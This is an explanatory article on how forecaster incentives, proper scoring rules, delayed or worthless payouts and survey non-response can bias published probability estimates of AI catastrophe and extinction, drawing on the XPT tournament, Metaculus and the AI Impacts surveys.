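# How incentives for forecasters shape probability estimates of AI catastrophe

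## What a probability estimate is and how it can be rewarded

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants in a forecasting tournament how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people who had been highly accurate in earlier tournaments, mostly on short-range geopolitical questions. Such gaps may come partly from how organisers reward forecasters.

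Published estimates of the danger from AI differ by more than a factor of ten, and they come from surveys, forecasting websites, betting markets and tournaments. These settings differ in their rewards, but also in who makes the forecasts, how the questions are worded and sometimes which event is being forecast. Unless a source defines it otherwise, an AI catastrophe here means an event caused by AI that kills at least 10% of people within about five years. AI extinction means the end of humanity or something close to it, and the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) set the threshold at a population below 5,000. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes the XPT as an effort to get good forecasts from 169 people by giving them incentives for thoughtful estimates, explanations, persuasion and updating.

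### Belief and report

A probability of 3% for an event that can happen only once describes how strongly somebody believes that the event will happen, not how often it happens. She expects it about as strongly as she would expect to draw a red ball from an urn with 3 red balls among 100. Statisticians call this a subjective probability. Two well-informed people can hold different ones, and if humanity survived to 2100, that would not show whether a forecaster who said 0.38% or one who said 3% had the better estimate, because both expected survival.

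Researchers can observe only the probability a person reports, not the belief behind it. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas, 2021) gives the example of American Democrats and Republicans, who state very different probabilities for the same election result. They may disagree, or they may hold similar views and exaggerate in favour of their own party, and the stated probabilities would look the same in either case.

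### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is calibrated if events she gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Discrimination is the ability to tell more likely events from less likely ones. The Brier score reflects both. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is her average over many questions, and lower scores are better.

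*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) uses a toy example to show why calibration is not enough. Suppose it rains every other day without fail, and three forecasters each give a daily probability of rain.

| Forecast on wet days | Forecast on dry days | Error from miscalibration | Error from poor sorting | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
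| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, because it rains on half the days, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. The one who says 75% and 25% is miscalibrated, but her Brier score is a quarter as large (lower is better), and anyone who has seen her record could correct her forecasts by reading 75% as "rain" and 25% as "no rain". The Brier score is the sum of the two error columns. Foster and Hart also cite a 1998 theorem that a forecaster can guarantee good calibration by following a mechanical procedure, whatever the weather does and however little she knows about it. They conclude that calibration alone cannot identify an expert.

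Similarly, a forecaster who gave a 3% probability to each of a hundred possible disasters, three of which then happened, would be perfectly calibrated without having helped anyone know which three to prepare for.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a reward or a penalty. The rule is proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) trace the idea to a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier, who wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit.

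That Brier's score has this property takes only a few lines to prove. Let *p* be the probability a forecaster believes and *r* the probability she reports. She expects the event with probability *p*, in which case her penalty is (1 − *r*)². With probability 1 − *p* she expects no event and a penalty of *r*². Her expected penalty is therefore

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p* − 2*pr* + *r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

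Her report doesn't affect the term *p*(1 − *p*). The other term is a square, which is zero when *r* = *p* and positive otherwise, so she minimizes her expected penalty only by reporting *p*. In an example from *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007), a forecaster who believes an event is 60% likely and says so expects a penalty of 0.24. If she said 100%, she would expect 0.40.

Some payment rules that look sensible reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose an organiser pays a forecaster in proportion to the probability she gave to what actually happened: *r* if the event occurs and 1 − *r* if it does not. If she believes the event has probability *p*, her expected pay is *pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*), or (1 − *p*) + *r*(2*p* − 1). This rises with *r* when *p* is above one half, so she should report 100%, and falls with *r* when *p* is below one half, so she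 should report 0%. The thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a weather forecaster who believes in a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. Reporting these beliefs earns her an expected 0.54, while claiming to be certain of sun earns her 0.70. Under such a rule, the superforecaster at 0.38% and the expert at 3% would both report zero, so the record would not show that they disagreed.

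The other common proper rule is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Reversing its sign makes it a penalty, like the Brier score. It is proper because the expected penalty, −*p* ln *r* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *r*), is also lowest at *r* = *p*. Waghmare and Ziegel note that, among forecasting websites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. The choice may matter little for ordinary questions, but the two penalties differ quite a lot for an improbable disaster.

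| Report | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Log penalty, no event | Log penalty, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |
| 0.38% | 0.00001 | 0.992 | 0.004 | 5.57 |
| 3% | 0.0009 | 0.941 | 0.030 | 3.51 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If the right figure is 3%, a forecaster who reports 0.38% has an expected Brier penalty about 2% higher than one who reports 3%, and an expected logarithmic penalty about 27% higher. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers found that the choice of scoring rule can change who looks skilled. When they ranked ten people who had answered the same 21 questions about world events, the correlation between the Brier and logarithmic rankings was only 0.15. One forecaster came third under the Brier score and last under the logarithmic score because she had made extreme forecasts and some were wrong. The sample is small,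 but the table shows the mechanism clearly.

Designers can also build proper rules specifically for rare events. *Who has the best probabilities* (MacKay, 2025) describes one for earthquakes, which always pays the forecaster 1 − *r*, where *r* is the reported probability, and adds the logarithm of *r* (a negative number) if an earthquake comes. A forecaster who reports 10% gives up a tenth of the pay she would get for reporting zero, while one who reports one in a million faces a far larger deduction if an earthquake comes. For AI catastrophe, it matters a great deal that under all of these rules the lowest report earns the most as long as nothing happens. Only the settlement after the event gives forecasters a reason to report more than zero.

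### What an incentive is for

A proper scoring rule may reward honesty only weakly. Suppose an organiser pays $1,000 minus $1,000 times the Brier score. A forecaster who believes 3% but reports zero raises their expected Brier score by 0.0009, which lowers their expected pay by 90 cents. The expected loss grows with the square of the gap between report and belief, so small misreports reduce expected pay very little. What people believe about the reward may matter as much as the formula. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) concludes from earlier experiments that telling respondents that honesty maximises their reward makes their reports more accurate.

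An organiser may also want forecasters to put in effort. Proper rules encourage this in principle, because a better-informed forecaster expects a better score. For someone who moves from 50% on every question to well-founded forecasts of 90% or 10%, the expected Brier penalty falls from 0.25 to 0.09. The gain is tiny for improbable events. If a forecaster at 3% could learn from a week's reading whether the right number is 1% or 5%, each equally likely, the reading would improve her expected score by 0.0004, worth 40 cents under the same scheme. Forecasting still takes time, and a participant commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* recalled spending about 90 minutes on a first forecast for a single question about pandemics.

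Rewards also affect who takes part. A flat fee attracts people willing to work for that amount, whatever they know, whereas a market offers a profit to anyone who knows something the current price doesn't reflect. Rewards also affect whether people change their minds in public. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* describes a market design in which forecasters report in turn and each receives her own score minus the previous forecaster's. A forecaster therefore earns nothing by repeating the last estimate but can expect to gain by changing it when she has new information.

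Finally, scores can show an organiser which forecasters are skilled, and so whose forecasts to weight more heavily later, but this takes many questions. On MacKay's figures for events near even odds, a forecaster whose probabilities are always ten percentage points off has a 16% chance of beating a perfectly informed rival over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400. Rare events require even more questions. If the right probability were always 3%, MacKay's formula implies that a forecaster who said 3% would need about 680 independent questions to expect a lead of two standard deviations in Brier score over one who said 0.38%. Nobody will ever have that many independent questions about human extinction, so organisers have to judge skill using other kinds of questions.

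Motivating effort can conflict with encouraging honesty. A large prize for first place attracts effort and attention, but MacKay points out that forecasters do best by being honest only if their pay rises in direct proportion to a proper score.

### Five ways of asking

Probabilities of AI catastrophe come from five kinds of source, which reward different things. A survey without rewards pays nothing that depends on the answer, so anything the respondent gains by choosing a particular number comes from elsewhere, such as the satisfaction of being candid or the approval of colleagues. A reputation-scored platform such as Metaculus gives forecasters points and public standing for accuracy on questions that have resolved, meaning that their answers are settled. In a play-money market, traders buy and sell contracts on events, and successful traders earn a currency that they cannot spend elsewhere.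 A real-money market pays successful traders cash, whether they wait for the outcome or sell earlier at a better price. In a structured tournament, the organisers choose what to pay for, which in the XPT included persuasive written arguments and accurate predictions of other participants' forecasts.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof that a scoring rule is proper assumes that the forecaster wants only to maximize her expected score. It therefore assumes that she is neutral toward risk, that the reward is worth the same to her in every outcome, and that she has no interest in how anyone uses her forecast.

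Few people are neutral toward risk. Under the Brier score, a report of 50% earns the same whether or not the event happens, so a person who dislikes risk will shade her reports toward 50%. In *Lossed in translation*, Offerman and Palley (2015) rescale the score so that a report of 50% always earns zero. A forecaster who believes 70% and reports it will then gain 0.64 or lose 0.96, for an average gain of 0.16. If she weighs losses 2.4 times as heavily as gains, she will report 50% instead. People seem to behave this way. In an earlier experiment that Offerman and Palley cite, 93 subjects faced events with known probabilities and reported one half in 15.3% of cases, though that was the correct probability in only 5%.

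The same pull makes forecasters overstate small probabilities. In the simplest version of Offerman and Palley's model, a forecaster with that degree of loss aversion who believes 3% would report about 7%, and one who believes 0.38% would report about 0.9%. The ratio between the two hardly changes, so loss aversion could inflate both numbers without explaining why they are so far apart. A known remedy is to pay forecasters in chances of winning a fixed prize instead of in money. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) explains that anyone who wants the prize prefers a higher chance of it, whatever their attitude to risk.

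Paying forecasters in lottery tickets does not ensure that they value a reward equally under every outcome. Tsakas shows that a person's choices among bets are not enough to separate how likely she thinks an outcome is from how much she would value a reward if it happened. Human extinction is an extreme case because nobody would be left to collect the reward.

The last assumption fails whenever the forecaster cares what others do with her number. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) addresses this problem for experts who advise a decision maker. Estimates of AI risk are used in arguments over regulation, funding and careers, and many of the people best placed to make these estimates have a stake in those arguments. Under the $1,000 scheme, a campaigner for stricter rules who believes the probability is 3% could publish 10% and lose $4.90 in expected payment. An employee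 of an AI company with the same belief could publish zero and lose an expected 90 cents.

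## Why rewards fail when the event is a catastrophe

Suppose a manager asks an adviser how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter, and promises her a fee for accuracy, payable when the quarter ends. If the firm goes bankrupt, it can't pay her, so she earns the most by reporting zero risk, however worried she is. Niklas Lehmann gives this example in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, and adds that experts on catastrophic pandemics would have just as little interest in a reward that comes after the catastrophe.

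The adviser wants the largest fee she can get. If there is no bankruptcy, proper scoring rules pay her the most for the lowest report. Only the prospect of losing money after a bankruptcy could deter her from reporting zero, but she gets no fee in that case whatever she reports, so nothing deters her.

The adviser's incentive to misreport comes from the risk that the fee goes unpaid if the firm fails, not from the scoring rule. If the manager deposited the fee with a bank that would settle it whether or not the firm survived, the adviser would again do best by reporting what she believes. This arrangement would not work for human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or collect the fee.

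### When the truth comes too late

Lehmann distinguishes four situations in which an organiser cannot check an answer on the day he receives it.

| Who can observe the truth | Example | Can the organiser reward accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the respondent, or nobody for a very long time | Side effects in a drug trial; very long-range forecasts | Not by comparison with the truth |
| The organiser, fairly soon | Demand for a product next quarter | Yes, after the quarter |
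| The respondent in the past, but nobody now | A witness's account of a crime | Not by comparison with the truth |
| The organiser, but only once rewards have become meaningless | Bankruptcy; global catastrophe | Only if the event does not happen |

A question about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100 belongs in two of these rows, because most of today's forecasters will die before it resolves and nobody would survive a "yes". A forecaster who expects no reward under either answer has no reason to work hard or to lie, but one who expects a reward only if the answer is "no" has a reason to favour "no".

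### How far reports fall

Most cases lie somewhere between a reward that keeps its full value after the event and one that becomes worthless. Let λ, the catastrophe-state value, be the worth to a forecaster of a unit of reward after a catastrophe, relative to its worth without one. With *p* and *r* again as the probabilities she believes and reports, let *A*(*r*) and *B*(*r*) be her penalties with and without a catastrophe. She wants to minimise

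λ*p* *A*(*r*) + (1 − *p*) *B*(*r*).

Dividing by λ*p* + 1 − *p*, which does not depend on her report, turns this into

*q* *A*(*r*) + (1 − *q*) *B*(*r*), where *q* = λ*p* / (λ*p* + 1 − *p*).

This is the expected penalty of someone who believes *q* and values rewards equally in both outcomes. Under a proper rule, that person's best report is *q*, so *q* is this forecaster's best report too. Because the derivation assumes only that the rule is proper, an organiser can't solve the problem by switching from the Brier score to the logarithmic score.

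The forecaster's reported odds are λ times the odds she believes, where odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. Tsakas proves the same relation for schemes that reward forecasters with chances of winning a fixed prize, so using such a scheme to remedy risk aversion does not help here.

| λ | Report if she believes 3% | If she believes 10% | If she believes 50% |
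|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 5.3% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 0.31% | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If two forecasters share the same λ, the value they place on a reward after a catastrophe relative to the same reward without one, their odds shrink by the same factor. Both estimates fall, but for small probabilities the ratio between them hardly changes unless λ is zero, in which case both estimates are zero. A λ of about 0.12 would turn the XPT experts' 3% into the superforecasters' 0.38%. But both groups took part in the same tournament, and it is hard to see why superforecasters would value a reward after a catastrophe at an eighth of what experts did.

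### What a reward is worth afterwards

For extinction in the strict sense, λ is zero. The XPT's threshold of 5,000 people allows for a few survivors, but with about eight billion people alive, a given forecaster's chance of being one of them is less than one in a million. If she would value a reward as much after surviving the disaster as before it, her λ equals that chance. A forecaster who believed the probability was 10% would then report less than one in ten million. The problem also arises on Manifold, a website where people bet play money. *scrooge mcduck's shortform* points out that "yes" bettors on AI extinction there can't win without being dead, and considers the prices uninformative partly for this reason.

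A reward can keep some of its value in a catastrophe that kills 10% of people, because the forecaster would probably survive. How much it keeps depends on whether she does survive, whether the organiser still exists and pays her, and what money can then buy. Suppose she has a 90% chance of surviving and, if she survives, a 50% chance of being paid in money worth as much to her as before. Her λ is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so she would report 4.8% if she believed the probability was 10%. If the disaster left her poor, each dollar might matter twice as much to her, which would raise λ to 0.9 and her report to 9.1%. If it destroyed the currency, λ would be close to zero again.

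Reputation may even be worth more after such an event. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) observes that the public often evaluates forecasts only after an extreme event, particularly one that forecasters missed. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that this rewards exaggeration because nobody checks a forecast of disaster unless the disaster happens, in which case the person who predicted it benefits greatly. In the formula, λ is then above 1. If a forecaster wants attention, and being right about a catastrophe would earn her five times as much of it as being right that none would happen, her best strategy is to report 13% when she believes 3%.

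The same person could therefore have reason to overstate the chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity and understate the chance of one that kills everybody. Organisers who ask both questions could look for this pattern, which would be odd because anything that raises the first probability usually raises the second.

### Payment decades away

Even if somebody were certain to be alive and solvent in 2100, a reward promised for that year would not motivate people much today. At 4% interest, compounded continuously, $1,000 due in 74 years is worth about $52 now. The week of reading that was worth 40 cents under the $1,000 Brier scheme would be worth about two cents if payment came in 2100.

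However, weak incentives do not necessarily bias forecasters. Lehmann's review explains that a proper scoring rule stays proper when an organiser multiplies every payoff by the same constant. It also stays proper if the organiser settles only some questions, provided that the chance of settlement does not depend on the answer. For example, an organiser who wants honest forecasts about whether ten scientific studies will replicate can promise to score whichever ones researchers eventually repeat. For the same reason, delaying payment equally for "yes" and "no" reduces effort without favouring either answer.

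The delay before a forecaster is rewarded usually depends on the outcome. A question about whether an AI catastrophe will happen before 2100 can resolve "yes" in any year, but "no" only at the deadline. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, show that this gives impatient forecasters a reason to overstate the probability. In their example, Alice has won the first game of a best-of-three match, so she can win the match in the next game, while Bob can win only after the third. An impatient forecaster gives extra weight to the outcome in which Alice wins quickly, and so overstates Alice's chances or, if asked about Bob's, understates them. Their formula for the best report is the λ formula with λ above 1.

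Over long horizons the effect could be very large. At a 4% discount rate, a dollar in 2050 is worth 7.4 times as much as a dollar in 2100. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 3% chance of a catastrophe with many survivors, expects it around 2050 if it comes, and would value the money just as much afterwards. She would do best to report about 19%. Early payment makes no difference for extinction, because nobody could collect it.

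Hoga and Lehmann looked for this effect on Metaculus, which awards points soon after a question resolves. They compared 775 questions that resolved on a fixed date, such as the outcome of an election, with 798 that could resolve "yes" early but "no" only at the deadline. When forecasters gave an event a 25% chance, it happened 23.2% of the time if the date was fixed and 17.1% of the time if it could happen early. They then compared how each of 202 active forecasters did on the two kinds of question, adjusting for differences in topic. For events that happened 30% of the time, the fitted forecasts averaged 32.9% on fixed-date questions and 36.4% on questions that could resolve early.

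The forecasts are clearly inflated, but impatience may not be the whole cause. To move from 32.9% to 36.4%, a forecaster would have to value points for an early "yes" about 17% more than points at the deadline, and half of the forecasts looked less than four months ahead. Interest at 4% a year adds little more than 1% over four months. People may be much more impatient for points than for money, or they may sincerely expect change to come sooner than it does. Hoga and Lehmann argue that a cognitive bias is not the cause, since forecasts are too low when the question asks whether something will *not* happen. This pattern rules out a general habit of giving high numbers, but forecasters who expect change too soon would also produce it.

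An organiser can remove the asymmetry by paying everybody at the deadline, regardless of whether or when the event happens. Hoga and Lehmann think this is the best option in most fields. For a question about 2100, though, every forecaster would then be working for the $52.

### Small penalties near zero

Even if payment were immediate and certain, forecasters could also misreport the probability of an unlikely event with little effect on their expected scores. A forecaster who believes 1% but reports 0.1% worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.000081. Her expected logarithmic penalty rises by 0.014 nats, the unit for scores that use natural logarithms.

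The Brier and logarithmic scores use different scales, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but the rules also differ in how they treat overestimates and underestimates. If the true probability is 1%, reporting 1.9% worsens the expected Brier score exactly as much as reporting 0.1%, because both are off by 0.9 percentage points. Under the logarithmic rule, the low report worsens the expected score more than five times as much as the high one. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, point out that for any event with a probability below one half, a forecast of zero has a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true probability. They illustrate the rules with a probability of 0.1%, comparable to estimates for a large earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck. At that probability,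 a seismologist who said 0.21% would, on average, get a worse Brier score than one who said the earthquake was impossible.

Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. *The problem with the Brier score* concludes that the score encourages too many forecasts at or near zero, which goes too far if it means that forecasters gain by misreporting. They do lose almost nothing by rounding 1% down to zero, but they also lose little by rounding it up to 2%. Such small penalties should mostly lead to careless answers.

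Those careless answers may not average out. Nobody can report a probability below zero, so there is more room to overestimate a tiny probability than to underestimate it. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) also cites psychological research in which people give too much weight to tiny probabilities that a question brings to their attention, as a survey about extinction does, and too little to the ones they have no reason to think about. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very improbable events, and that the published figures may be too high or too low.

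Karger and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for tournaments on existential risk. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* also recommends it for distinguishing very low probabilities from extremely low ones. The rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who reports a probability of zero for an event that then happens. This strongly deters forecasters who expect to see their scores, but it has no effect when λ is zero, because the penalty would come only after the forecaster's death.

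### Records that survivors keep

People can score a question about human extinction only if they survive, so every such question scored so far has resolved "no". A forecaster who always gave a probability of zero therefore has a perfect record on these questions, and anyone who ever gave a higher one has a worse record.

Suppose the real risk of extinction is 1% a year. One forecaster says 1% every year and another always says zero. Across all possible outcomes, the forecaster who says 1% does slightly better on average, with an expected yearly Brier score of 0.0099 against 0.0100. But humanity has only about a 60% chance of surviving 50 such years, and whenever people survive to compare the scores, the forecaster who said zero has the better one.

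This can happen even if both forecasters are honest. The organiser makes the mistake by using the record to decide whose forecasts to trust, and more years of data won't correct it. Earthquake researchers are better off because they can count the earthquakes that happen, but they also need a great deal of data. In a calculation by Serafini and colleagues, one model gives each of 10,000 cells a 0.1% chance of an earthquake, and a rival model gives a third of that. The proper scores clearly favour the higher model only if more than 12 earthquakes happen, and the lower one only if fewer than two do. If the higher model is right, there will be ten earthquakes on average, and researchers will reach the correct verdict only about a fifth of the time. The result will nearly always be inconclusive otherwise.

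Judging forecasters on other questions avoids the trap only if skill at forecasting elections or wars carries over to extinction.

### Would forecasters act on these incentives?

The forecasters in the examples so far care only about their reward, but most real people also dislike lying. Hoga and Lehmann cite research showing that people strongly prefer to be honest and to appear honest, and they suspect that this preference reduced the distortions on Metaculus.

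The temptation to lie about a small risk is also tiny. Take the $1,000 scheme again, with a forecaster who believes that extinction has a probability of 1% and whose λ is zero. By reporting zero, she gains 10 cents if humanity survives. If the organiser pays in 2100, that is worth about half a cent today, and few people would lie for so little. Delay and flat penalties therefore weaken the incentive to deny the risk as well as the incentive to work carefully. A logarithmic scheme at $1,000 per nat is steeper and strengthens both incentives. It would raise the gain from reporting zero to about $10, or 52 cents in today's money.

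An honest forecaster may still make little effort. In a review, Lehmann considers a respondent who has to work to learn more. If nobody rewards her for what she learns, she has no incentive to do that work, and she may sincerely report a guess that she has hardly thought about. Some people would do the work anyway because they care about the answer. Karger and colleagues describe the ideal participant as someone with "a burning desire to preserve sentient life", admit that few people fit the description, and propose testing different mixtures of personal motivation, recognition and money. They also favour scoring forecasters against one another, which provides feedback within days.

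Reputation gives forecasters a reason to care about their estimates long before 2100, but it doesn't give them a reason to make those estimates accurate. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, published a resignation post, and millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far more, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Anyone who publishes such a number can gain or lose standing within a day, but that depends on how an audience reacts, and the audience doesn't know the right answer either. A frightening estimate may win a forecaster followers in one circle and damage her credibility in another.

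Caring about survival also does not ensure that forecasters report honestly, as Tsakas's proof shows. A forecaster's incentive depends on how much better off she is with the reward than without it in each outcome. Her horror at extinction is the same whether or not she wins a prize, so it cancels out. It matters only if she thinks her report could change what happens, and then it may make her less honest. Karger and colleagues predict that people who see the danger as imminent will be the most willing to overstate it and the most likely to insist that the overstatement is sincere. The researchers would rather explain to policymakers why a risk below 1% can deserve attention than inflate it until policymakers notice.

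Tsakas also proposes a test for this kind of misreporting. In a version adapted to AI risk, a forecaster states a probability and then chooses between two coin tosses. One toss results in both a cash prize for her and a donation to safety research, or in neither. The other always results in exactly one of the two. If the prize would lose its value in a catastrophe, she should choose the toss that combines them, because she would then receive the prize when the donation has made survival more likely. If she values the prize equally in both futures, she should be indifferent. The test would show the direction of a misreport but not its size, and in practice it might show nothing, because no donation an experimenter could afford would noticeably change the risk of extinction.

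### Which estimates would be too low

Only some of these failures predict estimates that are too low, and the prediction depends on whether anyone survives.

| Failure | Effect on extinction estimates | Effect if most people survive |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards lose value after the event | Too low, towards zero | Too low, unless warnings earn extra credit |
| "Yes" pays sooner than "no" | None, if nobody can collect | Too high |
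| All payment is far away | Low effort | Low effort |
| Penalties are flat near zero | Noise | Noise |
| Only survivors keep records | Organisers trust low forecasters too much | The same, until a disaster happens |

Forecasters have an incentive to lower their estimates towards zero only when they expect a reward that depends on the outcome. This incentive should be strongest where the rewards are large and forecasters care about little else, as with professional traders, and weakest where people answer out of interest or duty. It cannot explain low estimates in a survey that pays everyone the same amount or nothing, because the respondents' pay does not depend on whether the catastrophe happens.

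## Surveys and public statements without rewards

A researcher who answers a survey about human extinction from AI earns nothing extra for accuracy. Her motives are a preference for telling the truth, an interest in the subject and anything she gains from being heard.

An extreme estimate can bring a forecaster more attention in a public statement than in an anonymous survey. In a survey of 1,000 people, a respondent who answers 100% instead of 5% raises the mean by about 0.1 percentage points, and readers never learn her name. If a well-known researcher posts an estimate of 100% online, newspapers may report it the next day.

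### Recent surveys

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. People can share this opinion about policy even if they assign very different probabilities to catastrophe. One person may want to stop at a 2% risk of extinction, while another would accept a 20% risk for the benefits.

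In another recent survey, 272 experts did give probabilities. MIT and the University of Queensland asked them how likely AI is to cause catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if development continues on its current path, and *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) charts their answers. The experts gave the highest probability, 21.5%, to harm from dangerous AI capabilities and the lowest, 12.8%, to harm from false information. False information could do great harm without killing anybody, so these figures are little evidence of how likely the experts think extinction is.

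Researchers still use a 2023 question about extinction. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes asking 241 language models from 33 developers that question. A language model has no career to protect or followers to win, but it learned from human writing and its developers then trained it further, so the 10% in the title is not an independent opinion.

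### The AI Impacts surveys

The 2023 question comes from AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley that surveyed authors of machine-learning papers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2025, its *FAQ* still described the 2024 results as "coming soon".

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2022 and 2023 editions of the survey. In 2022, 738 authors from two conferences took part, about 17% of those invited. In 2023, the team wrote to around 20,000 authors from six publication venues and offered them $50 each, and 2,778 responded. AI Impacts puts the 2023 response rate at 15%.

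Every respondent had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of such machines, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also received one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. The basic version was how likely advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Another version named human inability to control AI as the cause, and the third set a limit of 100 years.

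| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Share answering at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, through inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same as the basic question, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The median for an extremely bad outcome was also 5% in 2016 and 2022. However, Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by another team in which 524 researchers from the same two conferences gave the same category a median of 2%.

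None of these questions is about extinction alone. Permanent disempowerment could leave billions of people alive, and AI Impacts acknowledges that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability. The 5% therefore cannot be compared directly with the 3% and 0.38% from the XPT, which cover only outcomes that leave fewer than 5,000 people alive.

The answers also look like quick judgments. AI advances can't be less likely to cause the disaster in any way than to cause it through loss of control, yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was inconsistent, but a group with carefully considered views would be unlikely to produce this result. Respondents spent about 15 minutes on the whole survey, which covered many other topics. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*,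 Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, doubts that most respondents analysed the risk carefully.

AI Impacts separately examined people who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, meaning they had discussed the subject a few times at most. Their median was 5%, the same as the whole group's. AI Impacts takes this as evidence that worried researchers do not drive the result, which seems right. But perhaps people write 5% when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". AI Impacts replies that people with a tiny probability in mind would more naturally have written 0% or 1%, and that people who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers.

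### Why the median and the mean differ

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the same 1,321 answers to the basic question. Answers can't go below zero, but some are far above 5%, which raises the mean without affecting the median.

Suppose ten people answer 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 70%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 16.4%, nearly three quarters of which comes from the two highest answers. If the person at 70% changed her answer to 30%, the mean would drop to 12.4% but the median would stay at 5%. In the real survey, the lower half of the answers must have averaged between 0% and 5%, so the upper half averaged between 27% and 32%. A headline that researchers see a 5% risk leaves out those higher estimates. If the headline gives 16% instead, readers won't learn that most respondents said less than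 10%.

Someone who wants to influence the result can move the mean much more easily than the median. If one respondent in twenty believed 20% but wrote 90%, the mean would be 3.5 percentage points too high, while the median would stay at 5% because both answers are above it. The median is therefore harder to manipulate, but it also ignores how high the sincere high estimates are. For a policymaker who doesn't know which researcher to believe, the mean is arguably the better guide, because it is the probability she would reach by giving each researcher's estimate equal weight.

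Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, while the median remained at 5%. The share of respondents giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

### What non-response can do

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not respond to its survey. If worried researchers were more willing to take part, the survey overstates how common worry is. The odds that a respondent is worried equal the odds in the whole field multiplied by the worried researchers' response rate divided by everyone else's. This arithmetic resembles that of the catastrophe-state value λ.

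On the basic question, 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. Non-response could have inflated that share considerably, but the true share would be small only if response rates were very uneven. If researchers who gave such estimates were twice as likely as others to respond, their true share of the field would be about 31%. For it to be only 10%, they would have to be eight times as likely to respond. With 2,778 replies from 20,000 people, that would mean about 65% of them answered, compared with 8% of the rest.

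The mean is more sensitive than the median to who responds. Suppose one respondent in ten belonged to a group whose answers averaged 80%, and members of that group were three times as likely as other people to respond. Correcting for their higher response rate would lower the mean from 16.2% to about 12%.

AI Impacts relies on indirect evidence to judge how skewed the response was, because the response rate alone cannot show this. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Only around 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and 95% of those who answered at least one reached the end. AI Impacts calculates that the median answer to the extinction question would still be 5% even if everyone who dropped out or skipped that question had been among the least concerned.

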